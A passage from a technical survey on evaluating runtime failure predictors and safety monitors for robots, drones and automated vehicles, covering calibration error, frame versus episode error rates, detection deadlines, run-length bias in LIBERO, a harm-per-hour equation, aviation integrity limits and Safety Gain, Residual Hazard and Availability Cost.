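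Calibration also worsens when the base rate changes. B's probability of 16.9 percent is its precision at a 2 percent failure rate, so it is too high where failures are rarer. A robot calibrated on a difficult test course would therefore stop too often on a quiet street. Calibrating it on the street instead would make it overconfident on the course.

*RoboJev* (2026), a model that judges from images whether a robot has completed its task, had an ECE of 0.032 on a familiar type of robot arm and 0.148 in domains it had not seen. In the new domains it often underestimated the chance of success, so a monitor based on it would tend to raise false alarms. The paper suggests collecting labelled local data before setting a threshold in a new domain. Zollo and Zemel also warn that a low ECE in one setting does not guarantee a low ECE in others. In their tests, ECE differed by up to a factor of two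 between components of a single robot's movement, such as rotating the wrist and closing the gripper.

### Combining calibrated monitors

Ruchkin and colleagues wanted to estimate the probability that a robot with a mathematical proof of safety is actually safe. Such a proof depends on assumptions, such as where the robot starts, how it responds to commands and how noisy its sensors are. Their method gives each assumption its own monitor, calibrates each monitor separately, and combines their outputs into one probability that all the assumptions hold. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, so outputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give a combined confidence of 0.72.

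They prove bounds for two monitors, under several conditions that include a form of independence between the assumptions. With *e*₁ and *e*₂ for the monitors' maximum calibration errors, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ for the variances of their outputs, the ECE of the product is at most the larger of

4*e*₁*e*₂ and √(*v*₁*v*₂) + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₁*e*₂.

The bound is therefore tight only if the outputs vary little, but a monitor's output has to vary to be useful. If both outputs have a standard deviation of 0.3, the bound is at least 0.09 even with perfect calibration. For a weighted average of the monitors, the bound is never below 0.5.

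A second result limits how far the product can overstate safety. When the product is *x*, the probability that both assumptions hold is at least (*x* − *e*₁)(*x* − *e*₂), as long as *x* is larger than both errors. At *x* = 0.999, this lower bound is 0.998 if the monitors are perfectly calibrated, so the risk could be twice the estimated 0.001. If each monitor can be off by 0.05, the bound drops to 0.90, and the risk could be about 100 times the estimate.

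The last step relates the assumptions to safety. The proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold, so the system is at least as likely to be safe as the assumptions are to hold. A conservative estimate of the probability that the assumptions hold is therefore also conservative for the probability of safety. The bound on ECE grows by two terms that reflect how often the system stays safe even though the model or the assumptions are wrong.

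The team tested the method on two simulated systems. In one, an underpowered car had to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. In the other, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, with a one-in-three chance that a fin would jam. They collected 2,002 runs of the car and 194 of the vehicle. The table shows how well each method predicted safety. "Overstatement" in the table means the conservative calibration error.

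| | Car: ECE | Car: AUROC | Car: overstatement | Vehicle: ECE | Vehicle: AUROC | Vehicle: overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor of the state assumption | 0.285 | 0.699 | 0.456 | 0.111 | 0.796 | 0.316 |
| Monitor of the model assumption | 0.241 | 0.674 | 0.436 | 0.239 | 0.659 | 0.317 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.784 | 0.180 | 0.107 | 0.821 | 0.184 |
| Product squared | 0.213 | 0.784 | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.821 | −0.044 |
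| Logistic regression | 0.129 | 0.764 | −0.018 | 0.079 | 0.829 | 0.143 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.328 | 0.760 | 0.572 | 0.140 | 0.917 | 0.220 |

The product did better than either monitor alone, although its advantage in ECE on the vehicle was well within the noise. Squaring the product left AUROC unchanged, because squaring preserves the order of the probabilities, but raised ECE on both systems. On the vehicle, squaring also removed the overstatement, so the errors were safer even though ECE was worse. The Bayesian estimate had by far the best AUROC on the vehicle, but logistic regression had lower ECE.

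Ruchkin and colleagues then recalibrated the monitors, weighting overconfidence four times as heavily as underconfidence. On the vehicle, the product's overstatement fell from 0.184 to −0.080, but its ECE rose from 0.107 to 0.310. On the car, the overstatement hardly changed, because one monitor became more cautious on average but less cautious when its confidence was above 90 percent, which is when a robot would drive on. The team suggests using such confidence as an early warning, but not as the final basis for deciding whether the system is safe.

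The study used ten bins, so the safest bin covers every failure probability from 0 to 10 percent. A monitor could show no overstatement in that bin and still be wrong by a factor of ten at a failure probability of 0.1 percent.

### Calibrated predictions from camera images

More recently, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) applied calibration to robots that steer by camera. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, they trained networks to predict from recent images whether a robot would still be safe a set number of steps later. They used a simulated racing car, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and a small physical car that had to stay in its lane. They trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, which tends to distort the raw probabilities when one outcome is rarer in practice. They then tried several recalibration methods on separate data and kept the one with the lowest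 ECE.

Recalibration lowered ECE in 71 of 72 comparisons. For a simple image network at the longest prediction horizon tested, ECE fell from 0.139 to 0.009 on the racing car and from 0.739 to 0.006 on the cart. On the physical car it fell from 0.280 to 0.075, which is still substantial. A low ECE was again a poor guide to overall quality. Two of the racing-car predictors had ECEs below 0.001 after recalibration, but their Brier scores were 0.167 and 0.060.

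Mao and colleagues also used conformal prediction, which a later section explains, to calculate a margin of error for the probabilities in each equal-count bin. The margins covered the observed calibration errors 96 to 99 percent of the time. On average they were 0.04 for the cart, 0.06 for the physical car and 0.09 for the racing car. These margins are useful for a decision near 0.5. But with a margin of 0.04, a predicted failure probability of 0.001 could mean a true probability anywhere from 0 to 0.041. The margins vary between bins and may be smaller near zero, but they would have to be about a hundred times smaller than average to support a threshold of 0.001.

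Narrowing them requires data, which robots produce slowly. Zollo and Zemel worked in simulation because collecting enough runs on real robots to study ECE would have been too expensive. They used 500 runs for each combination of robot model and set of tasks. At a failure rate of 0.001, 500 runs would produce 0.5 failures on average.

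## Frames, episodes and deadlines

A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent means little until we know what it is a percentage of. If one camera frame in a thousand triggers a false alarm, a robot with a 20-frame-per-second camera has more than one false alarm a minute. If one delivery in a thousand does, a robot that makes 20 deliveries a day has one every 50 days.

So far, the delivery robot in the example has produced exactly one output in each situation. A real robot produces many, so both error rates need a unit. Common units are the frame, the failure event (an unbroken stretch of failing frames), the episode and the hour of operation.

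### Converting false-alarm rates

Suppose the predictor raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of clean frames, at 20 frames per second. A one-minute episode has 1,200 frames. If the frames are independent, the chance that a clean episode has no alarm at all is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,200 times, or 30 percent. The other 70 percent of clean episodes have at least one alarm. For a false-alarm rate *f* per frame and *n* frames,

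share of clean episodes with a false alarm = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

The same rate gives 72 alarms an hour. For false alarms to occur in no more than 5 percent of clean minutes, the predictor could raise one on only about one frame in 23,000.

Real false alarms tend to come in bursts. If a puddle that stays in view for a second causes each burst, every burst lasts 20 frames. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per frame then amounts to 3.6 bursts an hour, and only about 6 percent of clean minutes contain one. A tester has to count the bursts in a recording, because the rate per frame is a poor guide to how often the robot will stop.

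The alarm rate per frame or step can also depend on the controller. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) monitored a simulated robot arm that makes a new plan every few movements. Their failure score measures how much the plan changes when someone rewords the instruction. They set the threshold so that about 10 percent of planning steps in successful runs should exceed it. When the robot planned on a fixed schedule, 15.6 percent of steps exceeded the threshold. The figure rose to 33.3 percent when the robot planned more often while the score was high, because it then took more planning steps in the states that set off the alarm.

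Setting the threshold by episode avoids part of the problem. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) take the highest score from each of a set of successful runs and choose a threshold that only a small share of these peaks exceed. This limits the chance of any alarm in a new successful run, however many frames it has, if new runs resemble the old ones. Their best-known result, with the camera on the robot's wrist, is 95.6 percent of failures detected, with false alarms in 2.5 percent of successful runs. The averages over four training runs were 93.4 and 4.7 percent.

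Even a false-alarm rate per episode has to be converted to alarms per hour to show how disruptive the alarms are. If 2.5 percent of successful runs trigger a false alarm, that is 1.5 an hour when each run takes a minute and 9 an hour when each takes ten seconds.

### Failures that last many frames

Recall also depends on whether it is measured per frame or per failure. Suppose each failure lasts 20 frames and the predictor's recall per frame is 50 percent. If the frames are independent, it misses all 20 with a probability of 0.5²⁰, or about once in a million failures. If all 20 frames are caught or missed together, it misses half of the failures. If the frames are caught or missed in four independent blocks of five, it misses one failure in 16.

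A predictor that misses a glass door in one frame will probably miss it in the next, so the one-in-a-million figure is not believable for this kind of blind spot. Testers have to count whole failures rather than individual frames to find the real figure.

Counting frames also gives long failures more weight. Suppose a robot has ten failures totalling 1,000 frames. One lasts 910 frames because the robot is standing in front of a door, and the other nine last 10 frames each. A predictor that catches every frame of the long failure and nothing else has a recall of 91 percent by frame but 10 percent by event. The nine failures it misses could be more dangerous, for example if they happen when pedestrians step off a kerb.

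The choice of unit also changes the base rate, and therefore precision. One 20-frame failure per hour makes up 0.03 percent of frames but affects 1.7 percent of one-minute episodes.

### Requiring several alarms in a row

A designer can suppress isolated false alarms by making the robot brake only after several alarms in a row. If frames are independent and the false-alarm rate is 0.1 percent, the chance that two given neighbouring frames both raise a false alarm is one in a million. A minute contains 1,199 such pairs, so a robot that waits for two alarms in a row would make a false stop in only about 0.12 percent of clean minutes.

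Waiting for three consecutive alarms adds a delay of at least two frames, and usually more, because each frame without an alarm restarts the count. The table assumes that frames are independent and that recall on failing frames is 50 percent. Its third column is for a failure that continues until the robot brakes.

| Alarms required in a row | Clean minutes with a false stop | Average frames until braking | 20-frame failures missed |
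|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 2 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 0.12% | 6 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 14 | 21% |

When errors are correlated across frames, requiring three alarms in a row prevents fewer false stops but also causes fewer additional misses. If every puddle causes 20 consecutive false alarms, the rule prevents none of the false stops and only delays them by two frames. If the predictor catches either all the frames of a failure or none, the rule causes no additional misses and again adds two frames of delay. The rule therefore helps when scores flicker between frames, but not when the predictor consistently flags puddles as dangerous.

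Smoothing the score has a similar effect. One of Seligmann and colleagues' scores measures how far a robot arm's new plan departs from its previous one. Robots also change their plans during successful runs, and only persistent changes suggest failure, so the team uses a moving average that gives each new value a weight of 0.1. After a sudden jump in the raw score, this average takes seven updates to move halfway to the new level. On a real task with a drawer, more smoothing generally made detection more accurate but later, and an intermediate amount gave the best compromise.

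### Alarms that come in time

An alarm that sounds as the robot hits the door is of no use. A detection is timely only if

time of the alarm + time the fallback needs ≤ time of the crash.

Farid and colleagues' drone needs 0.5 seconds to stop, or 10 frames at 20 frames per second. If its perception starts to fail 20 frames before a collision, only an alarm in the first 10 of those frames can prevent the crash, so a later alarm counts as a missed failure.

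With this deadline, waiting for repeated alarms causes many more misses. If frames are independent and recall is 50 percent, a predictor misses the deadline in 0.1 percent of failures when one alarm is enough, 14 percent when it takes two in a row, and 49 percent when it takes three. A designer who counted alarms at any point during the failure would put the miss rate for two in a row at 1.7 percent.

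Whether a delay is acceptable also depends on the deadline. In the surgical experiments, alarms came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. That may be soon enough when a robot has dropped a needle, but it would leave the drone 0.02 seconds to stop. The average also covers only the failures that Huang and colleagues detected, and it doesn't show how many alarms came much later. For a robot with a known stopping time, the share of failures caught before the deadline is more useful than the average delay.

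A predictor can raise an early alarm by chance. At an independent false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per frame, 70 percent of failed one-minute runs would contain an alarm even if the predictor never reacted to the failure. An evaluation therefore has to compare the share of failed runs with a timely alarm to the share of successful runs with an alarm over the same length of time.

### Mean detection time

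In many robot tasks, failure means not reaching a goal, so there is no crash to set a deadline for the alarm. For these tasks, researchers often report how early the alarm comes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* divides the time of the first alarm by the length of the task's longest run and averages the result over the detected failures.

An alarm that is always on gets a mean detection time of zero, the best possible value. A predictor that catches only one obvious failure in a hundred can also score well, because the average excludes the 99 it misses. The paper therefore ranks methods by detection time only if they catch at least 40 percent of failures and raise no alarm in at least 40 percent of successful runs.

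It also reports timestep-wise accuracy, which combines earliness with both kinds of error:

timestep-wise accuracy = ½ × (average credit per failure + share of successful runs without an alarm).

Timestep-wise accuracy gives a caught failure a credit of 1 minus its detection time, and a missed failure no credit. An alarm that is always on and one that never sounds both score ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5. The paper's method had a balanced accuracy of 0.72 but a timestep-wise accuracy of 0.60. It raised no alarm in 81 percent of successful runs, so it must have caught about 63 percent of failures. The drop from 0.72 to 0.60 implies that it caught them, on average, after nearly two fifths of the longest run's length.

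Seligmann and colleagues penalise a missed failure by giving it a detection time of 1, on a scale where each failed run lasts from 0 to 1. An always-on alarm would still average 0, so they plot this penalised detection time against precision and use the area under the curve, where lower is better. They compute the area from the precision of an always-on alarm, which equals the share of runs that fail, to a precision of 1. A predictor that can only alarm on every run or on none gets the worst possible area.

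The area's worst value is 1 minus the failure rate, so areas from test sets with different failure rates are not comparable. Within one test set, the area can reveal a slow predictor. On simulated tasks with the robot model X-VLA, a method that compares successive plans had the highest average area under the precision-recall curve of six methods, at 1.00, but the worst penalised detection time, at 0.31. The team's combined detector had an area of 0.94 and a penalised detection time of 0.18.

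Neither measure contains a deadline. In a one-minute flight of 1,200 frames that ends in a collision, a drone that needs 10 frames to stop can avoid the crash if the alarm comes at frame 1,185 but not if it comes at frame 1,195, yet the normalised detection times differ by less than 0.01. Alarms at frames 120 and 600 differ by 0.4, although both leave plenty of time to stop. Giving a miss the same value as an alarm at the end also assumes that someone will notice the failure when the run ends, which is reasonable for a robot that runs out of time but not for one that crashes.

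Seligmann and colleagues reasonably avoid using a fixed moment of failure, because marking it takes a lot of work and the choice is arbitrary when a robot can drop an object, pick it up and try again. This objection is weak for a drone or a delivery robot, because the moment of a collision is clear.

### When run length gives away the outcome

Scoring by episode can also mislead when an episode's length depends on whether it succeeds. LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated tasks for robot arms, ends a run as soon as the robot reaches the goal, so failed runs continue to the time limit. In October 2026, Li and colleagues reported that successful runs on one group of tasks took a median of 13 planning steps, compared with 28 for failed runs. The number of steps alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000.

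A monitor can't use the length of a run to predict failure, because the length isn't available until the run ends. But length can influence any score that summarises a whole run, such as the highest value reached. Suppose failed runs last 28 steps, successful runs last 13, and a useless predictor gives every step a random score. In a pair of one failed and one successful run, the highest of the 41 scores is equally likely to fall on any step, so the failed run has the higher maximum with probability 28/41. The predictor's AUROC would be 0.68.

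The team tested four failure scores, each of which measures how much the robot's plan changes under a different disturbance or from one step to the next. The scores reached between 0.836 and 1.000 on whole runs. The team then scored only the first five steps, which every run reaches.

| What changes the plan | Whole runs | First five steps | First five steps, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the instruction | 0.836 | 0.480 | 0.600 |
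| Altering the camera image | 0.959 | 0.444 | 0.512 |
| Disturbing the network's internal activity | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.509 |
| Moving to the next step | 1.000 | 0.629 | 0.524 |

The third column is weak evidence that the scores are useless, because only 14 of the 500 runs failed and the margins of error are wide. The last column comes from another 500 runs with a distracting mug in the scene, and 51 of those failed. In these runs, only the rewording score was distinguishable from chance. If it had been set to catch 80 percent of the failures from the first five steps, it would have raised false alarms in 67.5 percent of successful runs.

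Random maxima alone would not produce an AUROC of 1.000. The scores must also rise late in a run, or be higher once a robot has gone wrong. Cutting the runs short may therefore discard some real evidence, but that evidence appears after step five.

Bedi's *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) had described the same problem in June for measures that pick out bad training examples. In the bad examples, the robot let go of a bowl too early and continued to the limit of 500 steps, while good examples ended after about 325. The length of the robot's path separated the two perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but this fell to 0.500 when Bedi cut every example to 324 steps. The AUROC for a measure of when the gripper opened fell only from 0.957 to 0.804. In 91 percent of the bad examples, the robot had already dropped the bowl by step 324, so the cut removed the effect of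 length but kept most of the evidence, which a cut at step five might not do.

### Comparing only runs still in progress

Li and colleagues also used a method from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. At each step, they compared only the runs still in progress, using the scores up to that point. These runs had all lasted equally long, so length couldn't distinguish them, and they could make the comparison late in a run as well as early.

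On the harder tasks, the rewording score had an AUROC of about 0.6 at each of the first seven steps, while the other three scores were at chance. The other three became informative from about step eight, and by step 12 two of them had overtaken the rewording score, reaching 0.70 to 0.79. A table of whole-run AUROCs would not have shown this order, because the rewording score was the worst of the four on whole runs in the earlier experiment.

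The comparison has its own selection effect. The late results use only 85 to 175 of the original 500 runs. All 51 failed runs lasted to the limit, so the rest were the slowest 34 to 124 of the 449 successful runs. A slow success may include a dropped object and a second attempt, which would make it look more like a failure than a typical success does. The AUROC at step 12 therefore measures how well failures are separated from slow successes only, and isn't directly comparable with the AUROC at step 2. It is still the right measure for a monitor at step 12, which also judges only unfinished runs.

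The share of failures among the remaining runs also rises, from 10 percent at the start to between 29 and 60 percent. A simple timer that sounds an alarm shortly before the time limit would therefore catch nearly every failure with almost no false alarms, but too late to help. Any predictor should at least beat a timer that sounds at the same moment.

It is unclear whether step 12 is early enough. Li and colleagues say that it leaves very little of the run in which to intervene, but a failed run still had 16 steps left. That depends on when the mistake becomes irreversible, which a success-or-failure label doesn't record.

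### One predictor scored by frame and by episode

*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) scores the same failure predictor by frame and by episode. The predictor is a small network that reads a robot model's internal activity and estimates the probability that the current run will fail. When the estimate passes a threshold, the robot retraces its recent arm movements and tries again. On 2,772 recorded LIBERO runs of the model π0.5, of which 135 failed, the predictor's AUROC was 0.908 by frame and 0.977 by episode.

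Scores by frame and by episode differ partly because every frame has the label of its episode. The opening frames of a run that fails a minute later count as failures, although nothing has gone wrong yet, and no predictor could be expected to recognise all of them. When episodes are scored instead, a few revealing frames can be enough to identify a failure. The same predictor can therefore have an AUROC of 0.91 by frame and 0.98 by episode, so scores from papers that use different units are not comparable.

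Run length may also inflate both values. LIBERO stops successful runs early, so the frames from late in a run come mostly from failures.

The error rates by episode are easier to interpret. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Threshold | Failures caught, of 135 | False alarms, of 2,637 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 80% (108) | 2.0% (53) | 67% |
| 0.90 | 96% (130) | 6.1% (161) | 45% |

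Lowering the threshold catches 22 more failures and raises 108 more false alarms, or about five for each extra failure caught.

In live simulated runs with three robot models, the first alarm came on average between 11 and 22 percent of the way to the time limit. These figures include alarms in runs that would have succeeded anyway, so they are not mean detection times for failures. Only 29 of 30,000 runs failed without an alarm, but Landeg and Tambe note that this does not show how often the interventions were necessary.

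False alarms also use up time. On the longest tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 94.7 percent of runs without the predictor. With a threshold of 0.99 and a retreat of 50 steps after each alarm, success rose to 96.3 percent. With a threshold of 0.90 and retreats of up to 150 steps, it fell to 92.8 percent, below the rate without the predictor. This is probably because retreats count towards the time limit and a lower threshold triggers more of them. These tasks had about 18 successes for every failure, so turning 1 percent of the successes into failures cancels out rescuing 18 percent of the failures.

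## What closed-loop safety asks of a failure predictor

False alarms slow down Landeg and Tambe's robot, but they can also make a robot less safe, because every false alarm starts a fallback that has its own risks. Catching a failure prevents harm only if the alarm comes in time and the fallback works.

### The harm equation

Suppose that a robot's perception fails dangerously *f* times per hour, where a failure is dangerous if it would do harm unless something intervened. The monitor misses a share *m* of these failures or catches them too late. When it does catch one in time, the fallback fails with probability *q*. The monitor also raises *a* false alarms per hour, and each needless fallback does harm with probability *h*. Adding these up gives

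harm per hour = *f* × (*m* + (1 − *m*) × *q*) + *a* × *h*.

Suppose the delivery robot has one dangerous failure per 100 hours, so *f* = 0.01, and its operator will accept one harmful event per million hours. If the fallback never fails and false alarms are harmless, the rate of harmful events is *f* × *m*. Then *m* can be at most 0.000001 ÷ 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

| Case | Harmful events per million hours |
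|---|---|
| No monitor | 10,000 |
| 95% recall, perfect fallback, harmless false alarms | 500 |
| 99.99% recall, perfect fallback, harmless false alarms | 1 |
| 100% recall, but the fallback fails 1 time in 100 | 100 |
| 100% recall and perfect fallback, but one false alarm an hour, of which 1 in 10,000 does harm | 100 |

In the last two rows the monitor never misses a failure, yet the robot still does 100 times as much harm as the operator allows. Even with a perfect monitor, the fallback must fail at most once in 10,000 uses, which is hard for a remote operator who has a few seconds to react. With one false alarm an hour, at most one needless stop in a million can be allowed to do harm. The 72 false alarms an hour in the last section's example would lower that to one in 72 million. These limits assume that each source of harm can use the whole allowance. If the three sources share it equally,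 *m* has to be below about 1 in 30,000.

The monitor reduces harm only if *f* × (1 − *m*) × (1 − *q*) is greater than *a* × *h*. The equation treats all harm as equal, so a designer who considers a bruise less serious than a broken leg has to weight the terms. It also has no term for completing tasks. A robot that never leaves its depot would meet any safety target, so *a* needs its own limit even if false alarms are harmless.

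Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, describes how to divide such a target under ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles. The designers start from an acceptable failure rate for the whole system. They then work out the diagnostic coverage needed for each class of error, which is the share that the monitor and other run-time checks must detect. Each class needs its own figure because a single undetectable class can account for all the failures the target allows. If a tenth of the dangerous failures involve glass doors that the monitor never flags, *m* is at least 10 percent however good the monitor is at everything else. Burton concludes that the designers have to make the perception system itself fail less often for classes like this. They can also lower *f* by restricting the robot, such as by making it drive more slowly in bad weather.

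### Limits on both errors in satellite navigation

Aviation has used limits of this kind for decades. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, specifies how reliable satellite navigation must be for each phase of flight. For a Category I precision approach, in which the pilot descends through cloud on instrument guidance, the position error may exceed a fixed alert limit without a warning within 6 seconds in at most 2 out of 10 million approaches. ICAO calls this requirement integrity.

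A second requirement, continuity, limits the probability that the guidance drops out unexpectedly to 8 in a million in any 15 seconds. Both false alerts and real outages count towards this limit because either can force the pilot to abandon the approach.

The standard for airborne receivers shows how the harm equation's first term affects the miss rate a monitor can have. For flight between airports, ICAO allows one unannounced position failure per 10 million hours. Engineers assume about one satellite fault per 10,000 hours, so a receiver that checks the satellites against one another may miss one fault in 1,000. It may raise a false alert in no more than about one check in 3 million. The receiver's monitor can miss a fraction of failures ten times as large as the delivery robot's monitor can and still meet a target ten times stricter, because the faults it looks for are a hundred times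 rarer.

Each of these requirements specifies a size of error, a deadline or a unit of exposure, such as an approach or an hour, and an AUROC includes none of these. Camera perception also lacks an equivalent of the satellite fault rate, because *f* depends on the streets where the robot drives. Burton likewise says that any measured failure rate for such systems is an approximation, because nobody knows exactly how often each difficult condition occurs.

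### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures of a monitor's effect on the whole system. The measures compare the robot with its monitor, the same robot without it, and an ideal robot whose perception is always right. For each perception output, the tester scores how safe the rest of the run is and how much of its mission the robot completes, then averages the scores over all outputs.

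- Safety Gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it.
- Residual Hazard = safety with perfect perception − safety with the monitor.
- Availability Cost = mission progress without the monitor − mission progress with it.

Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the hazard that the robot would pose without a monitor.

The simplest scoring gives an output no safety points if it is a missed failure, no mission points if it is a false alarm, and full points otherwise. With base rate *b*, Safety Gain is then *b* × recall, Residual Hazard is *b* × the missed-failure rate, and Availability Cost is (1 − *b*) × the false-alarm rate. A scores 0.018, 0.002 and 0 on these measures, and B scores 0.020, 0 and 0.098. These scores only restate the table of four outcomes, but the measures add information when the points come from what the robot actually does.

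Guerin and colleagues showed the difference in a driving simulator. A car drove along a city street until a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The car braked if its object detector found a pedestrian in a zone ahead. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if detections were inconsistent between frames, such as an object suddenly appearing. They ran the scene 53 times, for 220 frames each, with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and shifted pixels.

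The same monitor was scored in two ways. The first counted an image as a failure if the detector missed an object or reported one that wasn't there. The second counted collisions and the time the car spent driving.

| | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored frame by frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Scored by accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

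Without the monitor, 15 percent of the runs would have ended in an accident. It prevented only half of those accidents and cut driving time by 80 percent. It still looks useful when judged frame by frame, because it caught 76 percent of the failures and raised false alarms on about 9 percent of the other images.

Most of the lost time is due to the length of the runs. A single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, and a monitor that flags 9 percent of good images is almost certain to flag one early in a run of 220 images. The accident figures may be too favourable, because the simulated car stopped within a single frame. A real car needs some distance to brake, so some of the alarms that prevented a collision here would have come too late.

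### When rejecting a good option is dangerous

Stopping a car usually just causes a delay, but for a drone that has to land in an emergency, a false alarm can be as bad as a miss. In *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022) studied a drone that photographs a city from about 50 metres up. A network labels every pixel as road, building, tree and so on, and the drone ranks possible landing sites that contain no roads, cars or buildings. A monitor then checks the sites in order, starting with the best, until it accepts one. If it rejects them all, the drone switches off its motors and opens a parachute where it is, even over a busy road.

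One monitor relabelled each site at full image resolution. A stricter version also treated a pixel as unsafe whenever the network's output was ambiguous between a safe and an unsafe label. The safety gain in the table is the average reduction in the hazard score of the final landing site. A site with any unsafe pixel scores 1, and all other sites score at most 0.5.

| Images | Monitor | Recall | False-alarm rate | Safety gain |
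|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | Full resolution | 81.6% | 10.5% | 0.144 |
| Undisturbed | Stricter version | 89.6% | 18.7% | 0.122 |
| Shifted pixels | Full resolution | 69.5% | 14.1% | 0.134 |
| Shifted pixels | Stricter version | 80.8% | 25.4% | 0.053 |
| Changed brightness | Full resolution | 86.3% | 16.5% | 0.144 |
| Changed brightness | Stricter version | 93.0% | 25.1% | 0.164 |

The stricter monitor had higher recall in all six conditions the team tested, but it improved safety more only when brightness was changed. With 70 images per condition, some of the differences are too small to mean much, but the drop from 0.134 to 0.053 is large. Choosing the monitor with the highest recall would usually have made this drone less safe.

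A third method, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, hardly changed the results. It also took between 24 and 47 seconds per image, which may be too long for a drone in trouble.

In their paper on the three measures, Guerin and colleagues scored the full-resolution monitor over all 420 images, disturbed and undisturbed. It caught 80.5 percent of the unsafe sites when each site was judged separately. But when they scored it by where the drone would have landed, Safety Gain was 0.108 and Residual Hazard was 0.212, so the monitor removed only about a third of the hazard.

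Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) apply the same measures to aircraft in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They tested a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. It made an error on 20.2 percent of 2,212 synthetic test images. They gave it three monitors. The first checks that the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the designers planned for. The second compares simple image properties, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The third looks for unusual activity in the network's final layer.

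| Monitor | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Share of images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% |
| Position and angle | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% |
| Network activity | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% |

Together, the monitors halve the hazard, but the last column, the sum of Safety Gain and Availability Cost, makes this less impressive. They catch 48 percent of the errors by rejecting 41 percent of the images, and rejecting 41 percent at random would catch 41 percent of the errors. Only the network-activity monitor is clearly better than chance, catching 20 percent of the errors by rejecting 11 percent of the images. Dario and colleagues consider the availability too low for safety-critical use.

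Dario and colleagues also tested artificially degraded images. Under the heaviest noise, the image-property monitor had a Residual Hazard of zero because it rejected every image, and Residual Hazard counts every rejection as safe. They judged each image separately, so they did not measure how rejections affect a landing.

### Which perception errors matter to the controller

The *f* in the harm equation is the rate of dangerous errors, not of all wrong outputs. Ferreira and colleagues note that a car that mistakes a tree for a street lamp may not drive any differently. Guerin and colleagues point out that reading a 30 speed limit as 20 is far less serious than reading a stop sign as a speed limit. A designer therefore needs to know *m* for the dangerous errors, and recall over all errors can be a poor guide to it.

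*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Weiss and Trapp, 2025) examines the case of a stopped car ahead. A single missed detection is harmless because software called a tracker stores objects from earlier frames. The tracker loses a car that the detector has already found only after nine consecutive misses. After five more, or 14 in a row, a crash is unavoidable.

Salvi and colleagues put the detector's rate of missed objects at 0.23 per frame in the conditions where they considered it reliable. If misses were independent, the chance of missing a stopped vehicle in 14 frames in a row would be about one in a billion. If the detector saw the vehicle in either all 14 frames or none, the chance would be 23 percent. A car that travels at 40 kilometres an hour and meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres would meet 80 an hour, so the expected number of crashes is either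 one in about 10 million hours or 18 an hour. Salvi and colleagues took the cautious view and counted every miss as a crash. The per-frame rate alone isn't enough to determine where the true crash rate falls between these extremes.

Burton sees limited use for area-under-curve measures in safety work, partly because they do not distinguish scattered errors from long runs of errors. Later processing can filter out the scattered errors but not the long runs.

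Salvi and colleagues also tested several monitors on real driving images, first counting every missed object and then only misses that would lead to hitting a stopped car. The detector missed something in 40 to 48 percent of the images, but only about 0.5 percent were hazardous. Their own monitor, which learns readable rules about weather, lighting and image quality, had the lowest Availability Cost. When only hazardous misses counted, it prevented none of the collisions (Safety Gain 0.0) and interrupted safe driving in about 3 percent of images (Availability Cost 0.032), so by these numbers it would have been better not to use it. A neural network monitor caught about 85 percent of the hazardous misses, but its Availability Cost was 0.769.

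Neither result is precise, because the shares represent only about a dozen hazardous images. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard should also add up to the same total for every monitor, but in the published tables they don't. Still, a monitor that looks reasonable when evaluated on all errors can clearly be useless against the few errors that cause crashes.

### From a confusion matrix to the probability of a safe run

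A designer can use simulation to find out how perception errors affect a robot or, for simple systems, calculate the effect. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) starts from a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each label for each true class. The calculation also needs the controller's rules and a formal requirement written in a logic that can express "always" and "eventually".

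In their example, a car drives along a road divided into 65 cells. Beside cell 57 there is a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car must stop at cell 56 if there is a pedestrian, must not stop there otherwise, and must never stop earlier. At each step the perception system assigns a label, and the controller uses it to change the speed by at most one cell per step. The controller brakes if the label is "pedestrian", slows to a crawl if it is "object" and speeds up if it is "nothing".

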